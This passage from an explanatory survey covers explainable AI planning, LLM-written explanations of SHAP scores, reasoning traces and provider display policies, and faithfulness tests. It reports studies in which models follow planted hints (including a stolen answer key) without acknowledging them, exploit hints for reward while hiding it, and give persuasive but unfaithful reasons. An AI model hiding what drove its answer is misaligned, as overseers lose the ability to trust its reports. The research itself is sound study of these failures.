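The search can be slow. On four test problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The program also has to know what the operator believes. The 2017 tests supplied this information, but a real system would have to estimate it. Several explanations may be equally short, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people do not value them equally.

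In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with maps of a building damaged in a disaster. In the first study, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate who had an outdated map. Most participants who could say as much as they liked listed all the differences between the maps, while most who were asked to be brief gave something close to the minimal explanation.

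In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which corrected their map. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. However, the study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it can't show how much the corrections helped. All the routes were also possible to follow, so participants never had to catch a plan that would fail.

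Model reconciliation treats the system's model as correct. If the robot's map is out of date, the method will give a false correction to a commander who was right. Still, a correction such as "The east corridor is blocked" is specific, so a commander who can see the corridor can reject it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this and suggest that the operator could then have the robot's model updated. They also warn that a system allowed to give false corrections could deceive the operator into thinking its plan is optimal.

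### Testing the operator's alternative

A system can also answer "Why not the other route?" by working out what would happen on that route. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the operator's question as an extra constraint. For example, a dispatcher can ask why the drone isn't flying over the ridge without saying why she prefers that route. The planner then adds a rule that the drone must fly over the ridge, plans again and compares the two results.

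*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) applies a similar comparison to a robot searching a grid for a missing person. The user draws an alternative path, and the program calculates how often each option would achieve each goal, averaging over all the places the person might be and giving less weight to later results. In one example, finding the person is worth 500 points and visiting a location of interest is worth 3.

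| Option | Expected rate of finding the person | Expected rate of visiting the location | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 | 366 |
| User's path | 0.296 | 0.684 | 150 |

The last column is calculated from the other two; for the robot's policy, it is 500 × 0.731 + 3 × 0.036. The comparison shows that the robot gives up the location of interest for a much better chance of finding the person. It also shows the values behind that choice, so a user who considers the location more important can ask for different weights.

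In the example's run, the user's path would have scored 334 points, against 270 for the robot's choice, because the person happened to be near the end of the user's path. An explanation based on that one outcome would have made the robot's decision look wrong. The averages show that the decision was the better one given what the robot knew at the start.

The comparison favours the robot in one way, because its policy responds to new sensor readings while the user's path is fixed. A real searcher would also change course after spotting something, and Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test the explanations on users, and they wrote the sample sentences by hand. In one, they write that the robot's policy finds the person "about twice as often", but the ratio in the table is nearly 2.5.

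### Language models that put scores into words

Templates work well for a robot with a few known states. But a model that predicts house prices or credit risk may use dozens of features, and template sentences about that many become clumsy. Researchers therefore calculate how important each feature is and have a language model write the explanation.

These scores usually come from a method called SHAP. It gives each feature a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. A SHAP explanation therefore shows why this price differs from the average price, which may not be what the operator wants to know.

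Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, gave GPT-4o the largest contributions and a description of the prediction task. For one house, the input included a living area of 2,090 square feet and its contribution of 16,382.07. GPT-4o generated the explanation that the living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. Users can add a few sample texts to set the style.

A second GPT-4o prompt checks whether the values and directions in each text match the input. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test texts. It accepted one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. These figures probably overstate the prompt's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same 50 texts.

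The checker rated every text accurate when GPT-4o used the basic prompt without samples, but these texts were long and stiff. Adding one handwritten sample improved the style but lowered the share rated accurate to 82%. Adding three more samples that had already passed the checks raised it to 95%. These tests measured the quality of the texts, not what readers learned from them.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested their explanations on readers in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. Their system, XAIstories, used GPT-4 to turn SHAP scores into a story of at most eight sentences. In a survey about credit decisions, participants used either a story or a SHAP chart to pick the best one-sentence summary of the decision, predict the effect of changing two features and identify a statement that matched the explanation. They answered correctly significantly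 more often with the stories.

So the stories helped people understand what the scores showed about the model. The comprehension questions did not test whether people could tell a good credit decision from a bad one. In another survey, more than 90% of the general audience found the stories convincing, but GPT-4 had been asked to write a plausible story. It had also been told whether the prediction was correct, which a bank would not know when deciding on a loan.

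This sequence is still in use. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which studies social disparities in such texts, describes the same steps: prediction, SHAP scores, ranking and prompt.

### Errors in the wording

The language model can copy a number wrongly, reverse the direction of an effect or leave out a feature that mattered. A program can find these mistakes by comparing the text with the scores. Claims that the language model adds are harder to check. Suppose the scores from a credit model list a 48-month loan with a negative contribution. "The long loan lowered the score" stays close to this information, though "long" already implies a comparison with other loans. "The applicant needs a long loan because money is tight" adds a cause that appears nowhere in the calculation, yet a loan officer may find it the most persuasive part of the explanation.

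People make such additions too. One of the handwritten samples in *Explingo* says that male students tend to be more likely to fail, although the scores it describes concern the prediction for a single student. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes having a second language model extract the claims from each text. A program then compares the claims about the scores with the SHAP table and treats the remaining assumptions separately, because they can't be checked against the table.

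Automatic checks can also make mistakes. In one of Explingo's datasets, the sample texts used phrases such as "the larger file size". The checker had no information about typical file sizes, and it rated none of the resulting texts accurate in the two best-scoring set-ups. It also rejected a text that correctly reported that, according to the model, a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was overcautious about poisonous mushrooms. They suggest showing the original chart whenever a text fails the check. This matters most when the calculation itself is strange, because rejecting an accurate text without showing the chart would hide information that could alert an operator to a bad prediction.

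## Explanations written by language models

A trained model, unlike a template, learns from examples what people tend to say in a situation, so it can write a fitting explanation even when it has no calculation to draw on.

### Learning from players' spoken reasons

An early system of this kind explained a program's moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted the text to give the reason a person would give for the same move, and did not require it to reflect the program's decision process. They argued that people don't always know why they acted, but others still learn something from the reasons they come up with when asked.

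Researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played a game, which gave 225 moves with spoken reasons. From these they built a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any move. They used the grammar's sentences to train an encoder-decoder network, a type then common in machine translation. The network's input was the board before the move, the move, and the board after it. The encoder turns this input into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into a sentence, one word at a time.

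On moves kept out of the training data, the network's sentences matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched in about 17% to 20% of cases. This test shows how well the network learned the grammar and does not involve the program's reasons for moving.

Two years later, in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network directly on players' spoken explanations. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation for the player to correct. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves.

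The team trained two versions of the network. One received only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog and generated short explanations of the immediate move. The other received the whole board and generated longer explanations that covered what might happen later. For the same step to the right, the first version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second version's gave the reason that a more central position would leave more time to react. A program can learn to play *Frogger* well with only a limited view, so an explanation based on the whole board could mention objects that were never in the program's input.

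The user studies measured what people thought of the explanations. In 2017, 53 people watched three robots that moved identically and ranked how satisfied they were with what each robot expressed. The robot that gave reasons was ranked first most often, ahead of one that only announced its moves and one that displayed numerical values. In 2019, 128 people rated how human the explanations seemed, how well they justified the move, how understandable they were and how much confidence they inspired. Participants rated the network's texts above randomly chosen human explanations but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the network's detailed and short explanations, and 48 had more confidence in the agent that gave detailed ones, while 15 had more confidence in the agent that gave short ones.

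Human players chose the moves in the 2019 studies, so the explanations could raise confidence in an agent that had not chosen any of them. The studies also can't show whether such explanations improve decisions, because no participant had to accept or reject a recommendation.

### Datasets of written reasons

In the *Frogger* work, one program played the game and a separate network explained its moves. Researchers later used e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset, to train models to give an answer and explain it themselves. The dataset builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. Each example there has two sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is slicing bread" and "A woman is asleep" contradict each other, and a person might explain that she can't slice bread in her sleep.

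e-SNLI added human-written reasons like this one. A model trained on them learns to write what a person would write about a similar pair. The examples contain no information about how the model arrives at its own answers, so the model learns which reasons people give for a contradiction, whether or not those reasons played a part in its answer.

A model of this kind can produce the answer first or the explanation first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out both orders as formulas. Let x be the input, y the answer and z the explanation. A model that answers first generates

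y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

and a model that explains first generates

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The sign "~" means that the model draws its output from the probabilities on the right. The explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first; otherwise, the explanation depends on the answer. Some models learn to produce both within a single framework, but a language model that writes one word at a time still has to put one first.

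### Four ways to explain one recommendation

Large language models can write explanations from a prompt alone, without a dataset made for the purpose. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to read the chart of the patient with heart failure, and the model recommends keeping her for two more days. The doctor could receive an explanation in four ways.

| Method | Generated first | Model that writes the explanation | What the doctor sees |
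|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Recommendation | The same model or another one | Recommendation and explanation |
| Reasoning before the answer | Reasoning | The same model | Reasoning, then recommendation |
| Displayed reasoning trace | Trace | The same model | The full trace and the final response |
| Summary of a hidden trace | Trace | Possibly a different model | The summary and the final response |

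A **post-hoc explanation** is written after the model has made its recommendation. Suppose a model first outputs "Keep her two more days" for a hospital patient. It is then given her chart and this recommendation and prompted for a reason. It writes, "This is her third admission since the spring, and her kidney values are still getting worse." If it had recommended discharge, the doctor would still have received a sensible-sounding explanation, because the chart also shows that she has lost three kilos of excess fluid and no longer needs oxygen.

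**Reasoning before the answer.** The prompt instructs the model to go through the chart before it recommends anything. The model writes that the patient has lost fluid, that her kidney values have worsened for three days and that her medication needs adjusting under supervision. It then recommends two more days, and the doctor sees both the reasoning and the recommendation. Researchers introduced this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, mainly to get better answers. *ReTrace* (2025) describes how adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to a prompt made models much better at complex problems.

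Text that a model writes before its answer can change the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models almost always included a certain item in their responses, but the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time after the researchers inserted hints into the models' reasoning. This does not prove that the text contains everything that influenced the answer, which is discussed in "Whether the explanation describes how the decision was made".

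**Displayed reasoning trace.** Developers now train models to reason at length without a special prompt. The resulting trace is usually longer and less orderly than an explanation written for a reader. In the hospital's case, it might include the option of sending the patient home on Friday with a blood test on Saturday, along with the reason for rejecting it, that the clinic is closed at weekends. If the doctor knows that the clinic opens on Saturdays, she can see that this reason is wrong.

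She would first have to find that line. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which are words or parts of words. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words long and would take around an hour to read. *ReTrace* calls raw traces "rarely readable at scale", and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that even a faithful trace can make an error hard to find. The second paper also lists methods that reason without writing the intermediate steps in words, so there is no text of those steps to display.

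With a **summary of a hidden trace**, the model generates the same trace, but the doctor sees only a shortened version, such as "Compared discharge with further monitoring. Worsening kidney function favours monitoring." The summary takes seconds to read and may accurately give the main reason. But it omits the mistake about the clinic and the Saturday blood test that the model considered, so the doctor cannot know about either.

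An operator may see more than one of these texts, because a reasoning model's final response often contains its own explanation. This explanation can draw on the trace, but it is a new text written for the reader. In an example from Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, Claude has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning already contains the complete calculation and the result, 21, yet Claude begins the final response by saying that it will use the Euclidean algorithm.

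### What deployed systems show

The largest American providers mostly show summaries. The table combines a March 2026 survey in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) with the providers' documentation. An API lets other companies, such as the maker of a hospital tool, use a model in their own products.

| Provider | Through the API | In the provider's own app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Summary |
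| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary, off by default on newer models | Summary |
| xAI | No readable trace | Summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

*When the Chain Breaks* lists Claude Opus 4's full reasoning trace as available through the API, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. According to an older page, *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, with full access only by arrangement with the sales team. In the current documentation, no display setting returns the full trace.

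Anthropic uses a separate model to summarize a model's reasoning, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. Anthropic says that the summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the full reasoning prevents misuse. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the API returns no summary unless the developer asks for one. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the final response.

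OpenAI's API also omits the summary by default, and developers who request one can choose between concise and detailed versions on some models. OpenAI's sample request is a question about the capital of France. The summary gives one reason for the answer, that it is a well-known fact, and is mostly about how to phrase the reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes Gemini's summaries as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Google's API returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form, and Google notes that the accompanying summary can be empty.

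Whether people can read a model's reasoning trace depends partly on whether a company runs the model on its own servers or lets anyone download it. OpenAI hides the traces of the models it hosts, but its downloadable gpt-oss models produce readable ones. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that offer these models to return the full trace unless a request excludes it.

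What the doctor sees therefore depends on both the model and the hospital's supplier. If the supplier builds its tool on Claude Opus 5.5 and keeps the default setting, the doctor gets no trace or summary, only whatever explanation the final response contains.

### Changing the style without changing the recommendation

A developer can change the style of an explanation with one line in the prompt. For the same patient and the same recommendation, a model might write any of these:

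- "Her kidney values are still rising, so two more days seem sensible."
- "Her kidney values are still rising. They have gone up on each of the last three days, and this is her third admission since the spring. Two more days would allow the team to adjust her medication and repeat the blood tests."
- "Two more days are essential. Sending her home with failing kidneys would put her at serious risk."

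A prompt can ask for one cautious sentence, a detailed account or a convincing case. Earlier examples used prompts to shape explanations in this way. The used-car experiment had GPT-5.1 write as an experienced appraiser, and XAIstories asked GPT-4 for a plausible story. A prompt can also ask for reasons against the recommendation, as discussed in "Ways of presenting explanations that help people catch errors".

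Changing the style of an explanation can also change the recommendation, depending on which the model generates first. If a separate prompt requests the explanation after the recommendation is fixed, new style instructions can't affect the recommendation. If the model reasons before it recommends, an instruction to "make a convincing case" may change its reasoning and, as a result, its recommendation. To compare styles fairly, developers need to fix the recommendation first.

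Training on human approval can have similar effects without any instruction. In a common version of this training, a model writes two responses to the same request and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

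If both responses recommend two more days, any difference in their scores has to come from the rest of the text. Further training then makes high-scoring texts more likely. In the standard version, a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used to write a cautious explanation 60% of the time and a confident one 40% of the time, and people prefer the confident one in two out of three comparisons. The difference in scores is then ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a confident explanation by four, and its share rises from 40% to about 73%. The recommendation is the same as before in every case.

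How training on ratings changes a model's explanations depends on what the raters like. Most participants in the *Frogger* comparison preferred the detailed explanations, so training on their choices would have favoured longer texts. But some people in the 2017 study thought the robot that gave reasons talked too much. Raters also can't see the computation behind a recommendation, so they mainly reward explanations for being plausible rather than faithful.

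In real training, people usually judge the whole response, including the recommendation. Training can then also favour recommendations that are easy to defend with an appealing argument. Raters with the time and knowledge to check the recommendation can counteract this by rejecting well-written arguments for wrong answers. The *Frogger* studies show that the style of an explanation can affect people's confidence even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. "What explanations add to accuracy in controlled experiments" describes an experiment that varied persuasiveness and measured people's decisions.

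## Whether the explanation describes how the decision was made

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model that approves anyone who has been in the same job for at least two years, whatever they owe, and approves newer employees only if their debt is below 25% of income. The model recommends refusing an applicant who started her job eight months ago and whose debt is 45% of her income. It gives the explanation "because debt exceeds 40% of income". Her debt does exceed 40%, so a loan officer will probably find the explanation convincing. But the model would have approved her with the same debt if she had been in the job for three years.

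The explanation is plausible but mostly unfaithful. A faithful one would be "She has been in her job for eight months and her debt is not below 25%", which the officer might find less convincing because the bank has no such policy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, who would have no reason to doubt it.

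Debt does play some part in the loan model's answers, so the explanation is at least partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ.

They also argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers instead change the model's input and check whether the model behaves as the explanation would lead a reader to expect.

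### Planting a hint

One kind of test plants an influence that the researchers know about:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning or explanation acknowledges the hint.

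If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the texts acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. A consultant writes in the chart that the patient can probably go home, and the model changes its recommendation from "two more days" to "discharge". Its explanation cites the patient's weight loss and normal oxygen levels. A doctor reading both would think that two advisers had independently reached the same conclusion, when the model had only repeated the consultant's.

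Turpin and colleagues developed this kind of test in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed suggested answers to experts or arranged the answers to sample questions in a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

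Young ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models from nine developers, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

A second method searched each trace for telltale words such as "professor", then sent only the traces without any to a panel of three language models. The table gives the rates for both methods.

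| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

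For the expert hint, the results from the word search and the judge differ by more than 40 points. A trace can mention the professor and then give an unrelated argument for the same option. That trace passes the word search, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint can still fail it. A doctor would want to know how an influence affected the recommendation, and describing that is harder than mentioning the influence.

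These rates are therefore hard to compare between studies. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

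An operator who sees only the final response learns even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's study referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses did, so someone reading only the response would usually not have known about the hint. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt's instruction to select exactly one answer may simply have encouraged short responses.

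A hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so an explanation that passes can still omit other influences. The test also requires models that follow hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that the newest models follow them less and less, which leaves few cases to examine. They note that Anthropic reported having no workable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models in Young's study still followed hints often enough to test, switching to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model.

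### Predicting the answer to a changed case

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested explanations without planting anything. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it is not.

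For the loan, the simplest test is to lower the debt from 45% to 30% of income and change nothing else. From the explanation, a reader would expect the model to approve the loan now, but the model still rejects it. This single result does not prove that the explanation was false, because the high debt and the short time in the job could each have been enough for a refusal. The table adds nine more cases, with eight months in the job unless stated otherwise.

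| Case | Changed application | Reader's prediction | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt 30% | Approve | Refuse | No |
| 2 | Debt 35% | Approve | Refuse | No |
| 3 | Debt 20% | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| 4 | Debt 10% | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| 5 | Debt 50% | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 6 | Debt 60% | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| 7 | Debt 45%, different employer | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
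| 8 | Debt 45%, ten years in the job | Refuse | Approve | No |
| 9 | Debt figure missing | Cannot tell | – | – |
| 10 | Start-up company with no income yet | Cannot tell | – | – |

In case 8, the model approves a loan to someone with 45% debt, so debt above 40% was not a sufficient reason for refusal.

Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of correct predictions among the cases that the reader can predict from the explanation:

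precision = correct predictions / predictable cases = 5/8 = 62.5%

The measure excludes cases 9 and 10 because the explanation implies no answer to them. This avoids penalising an explanation for questions it does not address, but it also lets a narrow explanation score well. Chen and colleagues therefore separately measure the variety of cases for which an explanation implies an answer.

In the experiment, reasoning written before the answer did not describe the model's behaviour clearly better than an explanation written afterwards, even though reasoning written first can influence the answer. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned first and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards.

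Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility, with a correlation of about 0.01 when people rated four explanations of the same question. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a different measure of faithfulness, though in a small sample. It compared explanations across models, and larger models tended to write better explanations in general. Both results can be true, because a stronger model may write explanations that are more plausible and more faithful, while the more convincing of two explanations for the same loan is no more likely to be the faithful one.

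### How much explanations help with prediction

Precision doesn't compare predictions made with the explanation to predictions made without it. In the loan example, the explanation changed the predictions but didn't make them more accurate, since someone who ignored it and predicted "refuse" every time would also have been right in five of the eight cases.

Mayne and colleagues correct for this by having a second language model predict the first model's answers with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

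gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gain is zero for the eight loan cases.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% depending on the model. By subject, the average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

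Any sensible explanation might produce some of this improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by between 1.7 and 3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that outsiders lack. But most of the gain remained after the replacement, so most of it did not depend on such knowledge.

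Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models wrongly predicted the answer to the changed case. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. As in the loan example, the stated principle did not predict the answer to the changed case.

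People seem to gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

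### Whether readers notice a false explanation

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI system's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the headlines in different styles, some with explanations and some without. For some headlines, the researchers instructed the model to give a false explanation.

Participants trusted responses with false explanations as much as the others when they rated each response separately, but ranked them lower when they compared responses side by side. Operators usually see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to their situation.

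The experiment measured stated trust, and nobody had verified that the other explanations were faithful. It therefore shows whether people notice reasons a model invented, which is probably easier than noticing that a sincere-sounding explanation leaves out a decisive factor. The false explanations may also have ranked lower because they were less relevant or less well written.

### When an operator needs a faithful explanation

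Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's weaknesses, but an operator can sometimes still rely on one. Suppose a model answers that 8,633 is not a prime number because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Even if the multiplication played no part in producing the answer, it proves that the answer is right, and anyone with a calculator can check it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who also warns against confusing such an argument with a faithful explanation.

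The loan officer may be in the same position. If the bank's policy forbids loans to people whose debt exceeds 40% of income, she can divide the applicant's debt by her income and confirm that the refusal is correct. For this decision, it does not matter that the model was following another rule. (Whether operators actually make such checks is a question for "How people read, check or skip an explanation".)

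Whether the explanation describes the real rule matters for later decisions. The following day, the model approves a man with three years in his job and debt of 60%, against the bank's policy. An officer who believed yesterday's explanation would not expect this mistake. If she had known the real rule, she could have predicted that the model would wrongly approve long-serving employees with heavy debts. The refused applicant also needs to know the real rule. Otherwise, she may spend a year reducing her debt to 30%, change jobs in the meantime and be refused again.

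A faithful explanation of the model's rule lets the officer predict its answers, but she also has to know the bank's policy to tell which answers are wrong.

An explanation can help users predict a system's errors without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers, but users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. So better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful. A confidence score can also warn of an error without giving any reasons, as the robot scout's did. Such a signal works only as long as it correlates with errors, and a user who doesn't know why it works can't tell when it will stop working.

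The need for faithfulness therefore depends on what the operator can check. A proof or a simple calculation can justify one decision on its own. A doctor deciding on a patient's care can't yet check a prediction that the patient will return to hospital within a month, so she has more reason to want to know what the model responds to and where it is likely to fail.

### Whether to read a reasoning trace as a report

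In *Position*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues that people should not treat a reasoning trace as an account of how a model reached its answer (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). The group accepts that models often do better when they generate a trace first, but disputes that it shows users the process.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue that developers typically reward a reasoning model when its final answer is correct, without checking the steps in between. A sequence of words that makes the right answer more likely will earn the reward even if it isn't a valid argument. The paper cites experiments in which reasoning traces did not have to mean anything to readers for the model to answer correctly.

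Fluent prose is not evidence of a faithful report either. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces. DeepSeek used additional data and filtering to make the traces of its released model, R1, easier to read. Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the attention researchers paid to the word "aha" in R1's traces. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. In their view, nothing like this happens when a model generates the word, and the only difference at the next step is that the model's input is one word longer.

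The main reply is that a trace can be informative even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction test with reasoning traces in place of the explanations written for users, and again found that the text helped with prediction. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who similarly argue that traces can help people monitor a model's behaviour even if they do not match its internal computation. Young's keyword counts support this, since the traces mentioned the planted hints about three times as often as the final responses did. In the experiment described earlier, inserting text into traces changed the models' output, so the words in a trace can also affect the answer.

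These findings do not refute Kambhampati's group. Text can influence an answer without being a sound argument for it, and it can help predict behaviour without describing a thought process. The practical disagreement is over how much weight a reader should give a trace, and the evidence supports giving more weight to what a trace contains than to what it lacks. (The effect of traces on people's judgement comes up in "Ways of presenting explanations that help people catch errors".)

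The bank should change an applicant's postcode and see whether the loan model's answer changes, even if the model's trace doesn't mention the postcode. The best model in Young's study still failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in ten cases where the hint had changed its answer.

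## How people read, check or skip an explanation

A loan officer who reads "because debt exceeds 40% of income" can check the claim with one division. She may not bother, because the system is usually right and other applications are waiting. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to check by weighing effort against reward, often without being aware of it. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust, which makes overreliance look inevitable. If people are choosing whether to check, an explanation that makes checking easier should reduce overreliance.

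### Accepting, checking or solving

Someone who receives a recommendation with an explanation can accept the advice, check the explanation, or ignore the AI and solve the task alone. On the cost-benefit account, people tend to choose the option with the highest

value = reward × chance of being right − effort

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every recommendation takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. If checking raises accuracy to 95%, the average rises to 9.5 points, so checking is worthwhile only if the person would give up less than 1.5 points to avoid the effort.

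The limit of 1.5 depends on how many errors there are to catch. If the person never rejects right advice, an accuracy of 95% means that she recovers from 75% of the AI's errors, and

reward × (1 − p) × r = 10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 1.5

If the AI is right 95% of the time and error recovery stays the same, the limit falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.375. Someone who carefully checked a mediocre system may therefore have good reason to stop checking when a better version arrives, and will then miss the remaining errors.

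The table applies the formula to a hard puzzle, with invented figures for effort.

| Option | Chance of being right | Effort | Value if the reward is 10 | Value if the reward is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 80% | 0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| Check an explanation that is easy to follow | 95% | 1 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Check an explanation that is hard to follow | 95% | 3 | 6.5 | 44.5 |
| Solve the puzzle alone | 95% | 4 | 5.5 | 43.5 |

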